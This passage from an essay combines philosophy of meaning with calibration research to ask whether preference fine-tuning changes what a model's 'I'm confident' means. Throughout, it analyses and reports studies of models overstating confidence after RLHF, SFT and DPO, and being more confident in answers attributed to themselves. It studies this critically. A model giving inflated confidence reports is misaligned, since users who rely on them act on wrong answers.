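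Other philosophers concede more. Papineau allows that Swampman might represent things in the everyday sense, and claims only that everything that actually represents has a history of selection. He grants that if a Swampman ever appeared, teleosemantics would be false. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea takes a middle course, on which Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he acts, gets feedback and learns. Bence Nanay drops history and defines a trait's function by how it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman has representations immediately, but critics have attacked Nanay's theory of function.

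Papineau also asks what anyone would gain by leaving history out. One could define watches by what they do now, without mentioning that somebody designed them to tell the time. This would cover the same objects, but anyone who wanted to understand the mechanism would still have to think about the design. The argument is good as long as history and present workings match. They might not in a model that developers have just retrained, because its users may still respond to a phrase in the old way after training has started to favour it for a new reason. Rosa Cao makes a related complaint that historical theories fit poorly with how cognitive scientists and neuroscientists attribute representations.

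Unlike Swampman, every chatbot has a training history. A copy of its weights has one too, because a copy is a reproduction in Millikan's sense. The thought experiment still shows why, if history fixes content, a model's behaviour alone cannot determine what its phrases represent.

### A phrase that loses information

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right both before and after preference fine-tuning, but the model's use of the word "confident" changes as follows.

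| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that it calls "confident" | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that it calls "confident" | 20% | 85% |
| Share of all answers with the word | 56% | 91% |
| Chance of being right with the word | 86% | 63% |
| Chance of being right without it | 27% | 33% |

Out of 100 answers, the word first accompanies 48 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and 48 out of 56 is 86%. After fine-tuning it accompanies 57 right ones and 34 wrong ones, which gives 63%. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about a state by comparing the state's probability with and without the signal:

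information = log₂( P(right given "confident") / P(right) )

A result of 1 bit would mean that the word doubles the chance that the answer is right, and a result of 0 would mean that it makes no difference. Before fine-tuning, the result is log₂(0.857/0.6), or about 0.51 bits. Afterwards, it is log₂(0.626/0.6), or about 0.06 bits. The word's absence is still a useful warning, but only 9 answers in 100 now lack the word.

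For Skyrms, a signal's informational content is the list of these figures for every state, so the content of "confident" has changed. But Birch shows that content of this kind cannot make a report false. On Skyrms's account, a signal expresses a proposition only if it rules out some state, and it rules out a state only if it never occurs in that state. A false signal would have to occur in a state it rules out, which is impossible. In the example, "confident" rules out neither "right" nor "wrong", before or after fine-tuning, so on this account it expresses no proposition.

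Birch's remedy is to identify the signal's meaning with the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where each state has its own signal. If the model at that equilibrium says "confident" with all its right answers and no wrong ones, the word means "right" both before and after fine-tuning.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, keep Skyrms's informational content but add a separate functional content. They consider senders and receivers at an equilibrium, where neither side would gain if it alone changed its habits, and ask which states of the world help to keep the signal in use. A state helps if both sides do better in it than they would if the receiver ignored all signals.

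To apply this to the model, suppose a user gains 1 point by relying on a right answer, loses 2 by relying on a wrong one, and gets 0 by checking the answer instead. Suppose also that the model's original training rewarded it in line with the user's points. Relying on all 100 answers would give 60 − 80 = −20 points, so a user who ignored the word "confident" would do best to check everything and get 0. Relying only on the "confident" answers gives 48 − 16 = 32 points. All of the gain comes from right answers, so the functional content of the word is "right", even though 8 of the 56 answers that carry it are wrong.

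Describing the states more finely gives a weaker content. At these stakes, relying on an answer is better than checking it whenever the answer has more than a two-in-three chance of being right. A word whose function is to mark such answers means "probably right".

After fine-tuning, a user who still relies on the word gets 57 − 68 = −11 points, which is worse than checking everything. If the word has kept its function, it still means "probably right" but misrepresents more often. Answers with the word now have an average 63% chance of being right, so at least some must fall below two in three. If the word has a new function, it means something else, and the model may not be making a false claim when it puts the word on a weak answer.

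The loss of information fits both descriptions. Shea and colleagues give an example of a signal that keeps its content even though it is often false. Males use a costly display to advertise their quality to females, and low-quality males sometimes give it too. At one equilibrium, half of all displays come from low-quality males. The display still means "high quality", because only matings with high-quality males leave both sides better off than they would be without signalling.

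Any new content depends on what the word now does. If people rewarded it when it came with a polished explanation, it might mean "well explained". If they rewarded it on every kind of answer, no particular state of the world would explain its success, so the word would have no descriptive content. Similarly, Shea and colleagues conclude that a signal has neither informational nor functional content when the sender gives it in every state and the receiver ignores it.

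The word could also lose its content after fine-tuning because users learn the new figures and go back to checking everything. On Shea and colleagues' definition, it would have no functional content once nobody responded differently when the model used it. Millikan could still say that it has a function it no longer performs, like the broken can opener.

### What the history has to show

The most important fact is how the people who shaped the training treated the word in answers they knew were wrong. Suppose they marked those answers down for claiming confidence, and false claims got through only because they missed many errors. Then selection still favoured the word for marking right answers, and the false claims are failures to do that, like the many sperm that never fertilise an egg. If they liked the word just as much in answers they knew were wrong, selection favoured it for its tone.

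False "eagle" calls can spread because they do so little harm to the monkeys that hear them. In the example, though, a user loses 2 points from a false "confident" and only forgoes a gain of 1 when a correct one is missing, and the new pattern takes users from 32 points to −11. The change therefore cannot have happened because it benefited users. A taste for assurance and a failure to notice errors both remain possible causes.

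Some philosophers tie functions to recent selection, because a trait can lose the function it was once selected for. Penguins' flippers, for example, descend from limbs selected for flight, but they are no longer for flying. On this view, the latest round of training would matter more than centuries of human usage, but only if it selected the word. If "confident" became more common as a side effect of, say, a general shift towards shorter answers, the training gave it no new function. The word could still keep its old function if something still discourages its misuse, since weeding out failures can maintain a function.

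A belief or word can also gain a new function without losing its old one. Papineau discusses the claim that most healthy people overrate their own social standing, and supposes that this makes them more enterprising. The belief would then benefit people by being false. But it still has the ordinary function of guiding action, which requires it to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, for example, will be disappointed if the belief is wrong. Papineau holds that this guiding function determines the belief's content. By the same reasoning, "confident" could acquire the function of reassuring people and still mean "probably right", as long as selection continued to favour it partly for marking answers that users can rely on.

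### If teleosemantics is wrong

Some rivals of teleosemantics, such as the success semantics and convention-based signalling theories that Papineau discusses, also explain content by the success of the receiver's response, but without appealing to the past. On such views, the word means whatever makes people's present reliance on it succeed. Fine-tuning changes how often the model uses the word correctly, but the word's meaning changes only if users start to respond to it differently. Premise 1 is then false as it stands, though selection can still cause a change in meaning by first changing how people use a word.

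Readers who think convention determines meaning will concede less. On their view, selection may help explain why English has the word "confident", but training one model does not change what the word means in English.

Shea and colleagues describe their two kinds of content as simpler relatives, or forerunners, of the meaning found in language and thought. Premise 1 is easiest to defend in a similarly limited form, which says that an utterance has a functional content, fixed by selection, alongside its conventional meaning. A reader who rejects even that still has to accept the fall from 0.51 bits to 0.06. Whichever theory of meaning is true, a user who keeps relying on the word loses 11 points per 100 answers.

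## Whether preference fine-tuning is the right kind of selection

Premise 2 is that preference fine-tuning is the kind of selection that can give an utterance a function. The most developed argument for this concerns facts about the world, not self-reports. Coelho Mollo and Millière (first posted April 2023, final version February 2026) argue that training a model to be accurate gives its internal states the function of tracking what its answers are about.

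### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model that has only processed text can represent anything outside text. They set two conditions, taken from theories such as Millikan's and Shea's. A state inside the model must carry information about some feature of the world, and past selection or learning must have given that state the function of carrying that information.

Models can meet the condition about information indirectly. When people write about the world, their wording carries information about it, and a model picks up that information. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because of what others have told them.

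The condition about function is harder to meet, because the success of next-token prediction depends only on the text being predicted. Coelho Mollo and Millière call prediction the model's proximate function. They ask whether training also gives the model an ultimate function, one it performs by predicting tokens but whose success depends on the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is an imaginary DPO run in which judges compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the truer answers likelier. If a state in the model carries information about the boiling point of water, training preserves that state because it helps the model write truer answers. The state then has the function of tracking the boiling point, and it can keep that function even if the model gets the boiling point wrong. But they claim this only for subjects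 on which the judges emphasised accuracy.

That restriction matters for self-reports because a judge can look up the boiling point of water but not whether a model is confident. So the argument applies to "I'm confident" only if the judges' choices affect the phrase through the answers that contain it.

Preference comparisons can teach a reward model to favor a phrase such as "I'm confident" even if the judges ignore the phrase. For example, suppose a starting model uses it in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and judges compare one right answer with one wrong answer and always choose the right one. Only the winner has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the loser has it in 4%. A reward model that could not detect errors would learn to score answers with the phrase about 2.8 points higher (the natural logarithm of 64/4). If the reward model detected every error, scoring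 the phrase higher would not improve its predictions.

Actual reward models detect some errors and miss others, so training could make a model claim confidence more often, even in wrong answers, even if the judges had no preference for confident-sounding answers. Training would still have reinforced these claims because of the right answers they accompanied. By Millikan's method, a claim of confidence would therefore still mean that the answer is right, and the model would be making it too often.

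*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* reaches a similar view of training through a different argument. A model's states may mirror relations between things in the world, as a map mirrors a coastline. According to the paper, this mirroring gives the states content only if the model uses it in a way that explains its success at a task. On that view, RLHF can change the content by changing what counts as success. The paper concludes only that real-world content in text-only models is a live empirical possibility.

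Coelho Mollo and Millière think prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, developed internal states that encode the board. When researchers altered those states to change the owner of a piece, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. But most text doesn't follow rules as strict as Othello's, so this result may not extend to models trained on ordinary text.

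If prediction is not enough in general, preference fine-tuning can make a difference that behaviour does not reveal. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same weights. The first went through preference fine-tuning, while the second, by an extraordinary coincidence, reached those weights from prediction alone. States that got their function from preference fine-tuning in the first model would lack that function in the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière also use this point to answer Grindrod, who doubted that such a marginal procedure could make outputs meaningful. They argue that a procedure can add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a new standard of success.

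### Adjusting a single system

Natural selection works on populations, in which some individuals leave offspring and others don't. Gradient descent works on one set of weights, changing all of them slightly at each step. It doesn't involve selection among competing models, so it looks more like shaping a model than selecting one.

But the answers do compete. In RLHF, a model might write ten answers to a prompt, two of which begin with "I'm confident". If those two score above average, the update makes similar answers more likely, and the next ten might include three. The later instances exist partly because the earlier ones scored well, which fits Millikan's rough definition of a proper function. An animal that learns by trial and error is also a single system that changes step by step. Cojocariu (2026), a critic of Coelho Mollo and Millière, accepts in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that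 training involves genuine selection and disputes only what it selects for.

DPO fits this description less well, because the competing answers can come from a fixed collection and the model doesn't have to generate new ones. But training still raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to a rejected one. SFT has no rejected answers, so if an example contains "I'm confident", training makes the phrase more likely in that context even if people would have preferred the example without it.

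Another objection is that the penalty for moving away from the starting model may preserve a phrase's older functions. In the earlier example, a half-point reward for "I'm confident" raised the phrase's share of answers from 20% to about 65%. Since 20 answers in 100 would have had the phrase without the reward, the reward accounts for about 45 of the 65. The other 20, almost a third, come from the older history, in which people used the phrase for things they could vouch for.

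However, the penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, whether good or bad. If that model claims confidence in 20% of its wrong answers, the penalty resists a fall to 5% as well as a rise to 35%. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the equivalent constraint in DPO as a way to keep the model fluent. The penalty does not single out misuse of the phrase, so it does not maintain the phrase's old function in the way that weeding out misuse could.

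### Rewarding what raters believe

Unlike the imaginary judges, real raters can reward only what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that a model's representations capture only which words tend to occur together before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning directs them towards human beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that a text-only model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

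Preference fine-tuning might teach a model to track raters' beliefs instead of the truth. Suppose raters are right about 90 out of 100 questions and always prefer the answer they believe. A model that tracked the truth would win 90 comparisons against the opposite answer, while one that tracked the raters' beliefs would win all 100. If the model can learn to do either, training favours tracking beliefs.

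But the raters' beliefs may shape the training partly because most of them are true, for example if a developer wants accuracy, gives raters reference works and drops raters who make many mistakes. The 10 bad rewards are then failures of the arrangement, just as a student who learns a few errors from a chemistry textbook is still learning about chemicals. This resembles the dispute over the frog's signal. Neander's method favours whatever feature of answers the training made the model respond to, which could be agreement with raters, while Millikan's favours the condition that the consumer needs, and people who use the answers need them to be true.

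Raters are in a worse position to judge self-reports than claims about chemistry. They have beliefs about chemistry, but usually their only evidence of a model's confidence is its answer. At best, they can reward claims of confidence in answers they think are right. When they cannot judge an answer, the reward has to depend on something else. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's restriction to subjects where judges emphasised accuracy, "I'm confident" could then mean "probably right" after arithmetic and something else after an obscure diagnosis, and users could not tell the difference from the wording.

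Cojocariu's objection would apply even if the raters were never wrong. A frog's eye represents flies because frogs that missed flies went hungry, so the animal that represents the world is also the one that suffers when it gets the world wrong. In a chatbot's training, by contrast, a rater compares an answer with his or her own beliefs, and only the rater's judgment of the text reaches the model. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes from the raters.

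Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers soon associate "outside" with a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending that people step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on the settlers' writing.

The example shows the model is out of date. People can also be out of date about places they have only read about, yet their beliefs are still about those places. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that models depend entirely on people for their link to the world. They hold that this dependence explains how a model's states came to have content, and does not show that the states lack content.

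Borrowing is a bigger problem for "I'm confident" than for talk about fire, because the people who wrote the training text had no experience of this model's reliability. The phrase can become connected to that reliability only through preference comparisons in which claims of confidence and correct answers went together. As with Cojocariu's settlers, a problem arises if developers tune a model on questions that raters can check and users then ask it much harder ones, because its tendency to claim confidence will still fit the old questions.

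### The consumer and the rival contents

On Millikan's view, what a signal means depends on its consumer, and in nature the consumer usually helps to keep the signal in use. For example, vervet monkeys that ignored true "eagle" calls were less likely to survive. Preference fine-tuning splits this role between the reward model and users. The reward model responds to "I'm confident", and its scores determine whether the phrase spreads, but it is unaffected if the phrase is misleading. Users bear the consequences of relying on a wrong answer, but they seldom affect the training of the model that gave it. Raters stand in for users, though they rarely have to act on the answers they compare.

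If the user is the consumer, "I'm confident" means that the answer is probably right, because relying on the phrase helps the user only if that is so. Users have some influence, since a developer may train later models on their complaints or lose customers if a chatbot misleads them. On Shea's theory, deliberate design can also supply functions. If developers train a model's confidence reports to inform users, the phrase plausibly has this meaning even where the raters did a poor job.

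If the reward model is the consumer, the phrase's content depends on why raters approved of it. Approval explains the phrase's reward, but it explains the reward for "Paris is in France" equally well. If that were enough to make the phrase mean that a rater would approve, every sentence that a tuned model writes would have the same content. Similarly, the signal in a frog's eye persists because it helped frogs reproduce, but nobody thinks that it means "this will help me reproduce", because its content depends on how it helped.

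Preference fine-tuning may select a self-report because it suits the occasion. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text, defined by their makers, rather than directly representing the world. On this account, people mostly use the models to generate fictitious examples of such text. Applied to self-reports, this suggests that "I'm confident" marks the style expected in the situation. The phrase would be correct wherever a good assistant's answer would include it, just as "Yours faithfully" is correct at the end of a formal letter however faithful the writer is. It would be out of place in a poem, but it could still be correct in a medical answer that gave the wrong diagnosis.

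The phrase might also mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this is true of all model outputs because models lack the necessary intentions. Even if they are wrong, raters may have liked the phrase equally in every kind of answer, in which case it could do no more than make answers sound pleasant.

Other readings are possible. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training may give a model "alien" contents that match no human concept. For instance, "I'm confident" might mean that the question resembles ones on which confident answers scored well in training. Ordinary English has no word for this resemblance, which could accompany correct answers on some subjects but not on others.

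To help distinguish between the four readings, researchers could show raters two versions of the same answer, with and without "I'm confident", and see which they prefer.

| Possible content | Raters prefer the version with the phrase | The phrase is incorrect when |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is probably right | when they think the answer is right | the answer is unlikely to be right |
| A rater would approve | when it raises their opinion of the answer, for any reason | raters would dislike the answer |
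| This is the expected register | when assistants usually write this way, whether or not the answer is right | the style doesn't suit the situation |
| Nothing | equally in every kind of answer | never |

The results would probably be mixed. Raters might prefer the phrase in 80% of answers that they know are right and in 60% of those they know are wrong. The gap would show that correctness matters to them. But because the second figure is above 50%, training would encourage the phrase even in errors that raters recognise, and the phrase's success would depend at least partly on something other than correctness. Training would discourage the phrase in those errors only if the figure were below 50%.

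### Functions without assertion

A phrase can have the function of describing something without being an assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it deals with can sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. In their view, models without fine-tuning fail the first requirement. Models tuned for "correctness" or "groundedness" may meet it, but they still cannot be sanctioned, so they do not assert anything.

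If someone falsely says "I'm confident", a listener who was misled can hold it against them the next day. A low reward resembles this kind of sanction because it makes a false claim less likely in future. But it comes from a rater or a reward model during training, rather than from the user who is later misled. That user can stop using the chatbot or complain, and the complaint may help train a different version.

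This difference matters more for premise 3 than for premise 2. Sanctions help keep people's claims of confidence in line with what they know. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a tuned model's "I'm confident" can represent an answer as probably right without any comparable check on when the model says it. On their account, a false claim of this kind could not be a lie if, as is commonly held, lying requires assertion.

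Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which an AI system generates on behalf of a person. When a company publishes a chatbot's summary of its refund policy, the company could be the one making the assertion, and customers can hold the company to it. A chatbot's "I'm confident" is harder to treat as the company's assertion, because the company usually has no view about the particular answer.

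### Language drift under reward training

Reward can also affect words that it does not score. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training stage that rewards only checkable final answers. Models trained this way sometimes write reasoning that people find odd or unreadable. In preference fine-tuning, by contrast, the reward model scores the text it reads, including any self-report.

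Sullivan and Koller measure drift as a KL divergence from human writing, counting both the working and the answer:

drift = average over prompts of KL(human writing ‖ model)

RLVR provably permits unlimited drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the right answer but precedes it with the working that people would be least likely to write. Mixing ever more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, while the drift grows without limit. SFT puts a fixed upper bound on drift because its loss covers every token of the working. A model that moved too far from the example answers would have a higher loss than it started with.

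Another of their theorems shows that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward, so restricting drift always sacrifices some performance. This seems more alarming, but drift on this measure need not involve strange language. It is infinite if there is even one text that people might write and the model never would. A model that always gave the right answer in flawless English would have infinite drift, because people sometimes give wrong answers.

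Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that it would still involve meaning, because a model that wrote the same working as people who get the answer wrong, but then gave the right answer, would have to be interpreting that working differently. However, a model could instead write correct working in ordinary words. If people rarely solve the problem, its drift would be high, but the words could keep their usual meanings.

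The result about unlimited drift also leaves out the penalty used in RLHF. At the exact optimum with that penalty, whose weight is β, no answer's probability falls by more than a factor of e^(range of scores/β), which gives

drift of new model ≤ drift of starting model + (highest score − lowest score)/β

If scores span 2 points and β is 0.25, the added term is 8. This bound is finite but loose, since an answer could become about 3,000 times less likely without exceeding it.

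Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on grade-school mathematics, five times each with RLVR and five times each with SFT. They then cut off the models' working at different points and had three other models predict the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. The easier it was to predict the trained model's own answer, right or wrong, the more legible they considered its working.

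For Llama and Gemma, RLVR produced less legible working than SFT, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Models from different RLVR runs were also worse than their SFT counterparts at following one another's working, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. For Qwen, RLVR and SFT working were about equally legible. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Their results fit this explanation, but three small models and one dataset are limited evidence.

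Sullivan and Koller's examples show how hard it is to tell a change of meaning from a mistake. In one problem, a groomer charged $100 for a dog, less a 30% discount. A Llama model trained with RLVR wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and correctly gave the cost of the grooming as $70. Sullivan and Koller see this as a change in what the words refer to. It could also be a mistake that didn't lower the reward, which depended only on the final number.

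In another example, an RLVR-trained Llama model calculated two fewer than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23". Copying the word order of the question is a simpler explanation than a new convention for the minus sign, and the dog example has "$100 - $30" in the usual order. Strange sums were also not confined to RLVR. A Gemma model trained with SFT wrote "15 - 15 = 5". To show that the minus sign had changed its meaning, researchers would need to find one model that consistently used it in the new way and relied on that meaning in later steps.

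Evidence that meanings change is stronger where the receiver also learns. Sullivan and Koller cite two such studies. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) found that word meanings shifted when they trained language models together on games that required communicating about objects. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) used preference optimization to teach models to form new conventions with a partner during a conversation. In both studies, the training rewarded successful communication, so a new use of a word could spread if the receiver understood it.

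When a model writes out its reasoning, it is both sender and receiver, because it reads what it has written as it produces each new token. Training can therefore change both when the model writes a phrase and how it responds to it. "I have verified this" could come to work as a signal to stop checking, whether or not the model has verified anything. When the same words appear in an answer to a user, training changes only the sender, and the user will probably still take them in their ordinary sense.

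Fine-tuning could also change what a self-report means without changing its wording in a way that a legibility test would detect. Sullivan and Koller's test measures whether a reader can predict the model's answer, not whether that answer is right. If training moved "I'm confident" from right answers to wrong ones, the working could remain fully legible. Detecting that change requires checking how often answers given with that phrase are right, before and after fine-tuning.

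## "I'm confident": what changes after fine-tuning

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly compared models' confidence before and after fine-tuning. Most of these comparisons did not measure what the models say about themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about self-reports.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a model is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If the question is multiple choice, the researcher can look up the token probability, here the probability the model gives to the letter for Canberra before it writes anything. If the question is open-ended, the researcher can ask it 50 times and count how many answers agree, so 40 answers of "Canberra" count as 80% confidence. The researcher can also ask the model how confident it is, and it may answer "90%" or "very likely". Only this last measure, verbal confidence, is a self-report, and it is usually the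 only one that users see.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated verbal confidence, or the reverse. Researchers also use a hybrid called P(True). They show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model assigns to the word "true". As with verbal confidence, they ask the model about an answer, but the model never states the probability.

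### The early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. The largest models' token probabilities closely matched their success rates, as long as the options were lettered and the model saw all of them before choosing. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

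Versions of these models trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated, but a simple adjustment called temperature scaling largely fixed this on several tests. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5, which means they raised each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. With two options, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, so the model becomes less confident but the higher figure stays higher. The researchers cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could fix.

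The formula for RLHF suggests when this adjustment should work. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(score gap/β). Suppose the reward model favours whichever answer the starting model already found likelier, with a score gap of 1.5β times the logarithm of the starting odds. Then

new odds = starting odds × (starting odds)^1.5 = (starting odds)^2.5

and a temperature of 2.5 undoes the change exactly. If the score gap depends instead on something unrelated to the starting odds, such as tone, no single temperature can recover them.

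OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) also documented how RLHF affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. They also checked the public reports for nine newer releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of what outsiders know about the effects of preference fine-tuning therefore comes from smaller open models.

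Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's probabilities. For several of the chatbots they tested, however, stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among ten sampled answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 using agreement and 0.024 using stated percentages. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the errors were 0.445 and 0.350, so even the stated percentages were poorly calibrated. The advantage of stated confidence was less consistent for Llama-2-70B's chat version.

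Asking for alternatives also reduced ChatGPT's error on science exam questions, from 0.234 when it gave one answer and a percentage to 0.065 when it listed four guesses with a percentage for each. A model's verbal confidence depends heavily on how someone asks for it. Tian and colleagues did not measure verbal confidence before RLHF, so their results cannot show whether training improved or damaged it. They do show that damage to a model's probabilities need not extend to the confidence it states.

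### Why predicting text leaves a model calibrated

A base model learns only to predict tokens, so it is surprising that its answers to open questions are calibrated at all. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

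Imagine a set of questions on which a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, although that answer is right for only 60% of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each question has only two possible answers. The model's average prediction loss is then

−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

If it gave its most common answer 60% of the time instead, the loss would be

−0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

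A model that is miscalibrated in this way could still have a lower loss, so training to reduce the loss should remove the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss can't be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of the most common answer based on that answer's current share.

The rest of their explanation is less certain. They assume that models learn any easy improvement during pretraining. This adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own spread of answers before it writes the first word, because it has to adjust the probabilities token by token. To test this, they trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict that spread from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted best were also better calibrated on grade-school mathematics.

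This also explains an exception. Base models were poorly calibrated when they worked through mathematics problems in writing, because a model doing this usually cannot predict its final answer at the start. They were underconfident, in that the most common answer was nearly always right even though many samples disagreed with it. So a model can be miscalibrated without preference fine-tuning.

Reward training lacks this pressure towards calibration. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one 0 on the earlier questions with two possible answers, where the model's favourite is right 60% of the time. A model that gives its favourite 60% of the time scores an average of 52 points per 100 questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), while one that always gives it scores 60. Reward training therefore pushes the model towards always giving its favourite answer, although the penalty for moving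 away from the starting model limits this shift. The same applies to DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but they don't rule it out.

One study compared three models from the same lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The SFT and DPO versions differ by the preference stage, so this is good evidence that DPO caused the miscalibration in this lineage. Across more than 650 evaluations of models from several families, nearly all the base models that answered without writing out their working were well calibrated, while many tuned models were not. The tuned models were typically overconfident, but they were underconfident on grade-school mathematics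 when they wrote out their working.

None of this is evidence about self-reports yet, because a model could give the same answer 50 times and add "I'm not sure" every time. The reward in the calculation above depended only on whether the answer was right, so a model can become overconfident by this measure even if nobody rewards a confident tone.

### Instruction tuning as the culprit

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attributed worse calibration to SFT, the stage before RLHF. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on instructions and responses, which they call instruction tuning, and measured its token probabilities on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and longer training made it worse still. Responses generated by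 an OpenAI model worsened calibration more than responses written by volunteers. When they added RLHF, they found no significant further decline, even after three passes through the data.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, even though SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. Their theory predicts calibration only on material like the training data, and only if training stops before the model starts to overfit. A small, repetitive set of instructions that a model sees three times could easily violate both conditions. Zhu and colleagues found that more varied data did less harm, which fits this explanation.

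Their finding about RLHF is harder to generalise. The study isolates the preference stage, but it applied RLHF to only one small model and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA had prevented much of the damage to calibration in their own instruction-tuning experiments, so it may have limited the effect of RLHF as well. GPT-4, rather than human raters, ranked the answers for the reward model.

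### Stated confidence before and after

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* directly compares verbal confidence before and after fine-tuning, using the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. To measure verbal confidence, the researchers presented each of a question's four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The figures below are calibration errors, with the tuned models in their usual chat format.

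| Model | Token probability, base | Token probability, tuned | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

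Both kinds of confidence became worse calibrated in all six models. The results were similar when the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high" instead of giving a percentage, with the average error rising from 0.34 to 0.50. Most of the change came from the training, not the chat format. For token probabilities, the average error rose by 13.1 points when the researchers prompted the tuned models like base models, and by another 2.7 points when they added the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's.

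The stated percentages were already poor before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities were off by less than 7 points on average, but its stated percentages were off by almost 35. Preference fine-tuning therefore starts from base models whose "I'm confident" is already unreliable.

The verbal test is also harder than ordinary use. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that output "100%" every time would have an error of 0.75, and Gemma 3 4B had an error close to that. In a normal conversation, a model reports its confidence only in the answer it has chosen. A model could do badly on this test by assigning high confidence to wrong options it would never have chosen, and still give useful reports about its own answers.

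In the same design, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The researchers put identical answers in either the assistant's message or the user's. The tuned models' stated percentages were 18 points higher on average for answers in the assistant's message, and their confidence phrases scored 27 points higher on the researchers' scale. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points. Confidence across a question's four options should total 100%, but the average total was 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% for the user's.

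A model has some reason to be more confident in its own answer, because it normally gives the answer it finds most likely. The researchers suggest that the models also assume this about answers that someone else wrote and attributed to them. The models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when the user suggested them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's own. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had suggested it reduces the error without any retraining.

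It is unclear whether preference fine-tuning causes this tendency. The researchers compared the assistant's and the user's messages only in tuned models, so the tendency could come from SFT on conversations, from preference fine-tuning or from pretraining. The comparison of calibration before and after tuning can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning either, because the tuned versions had been through all of their developers' post-training.

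### What reward models prefer

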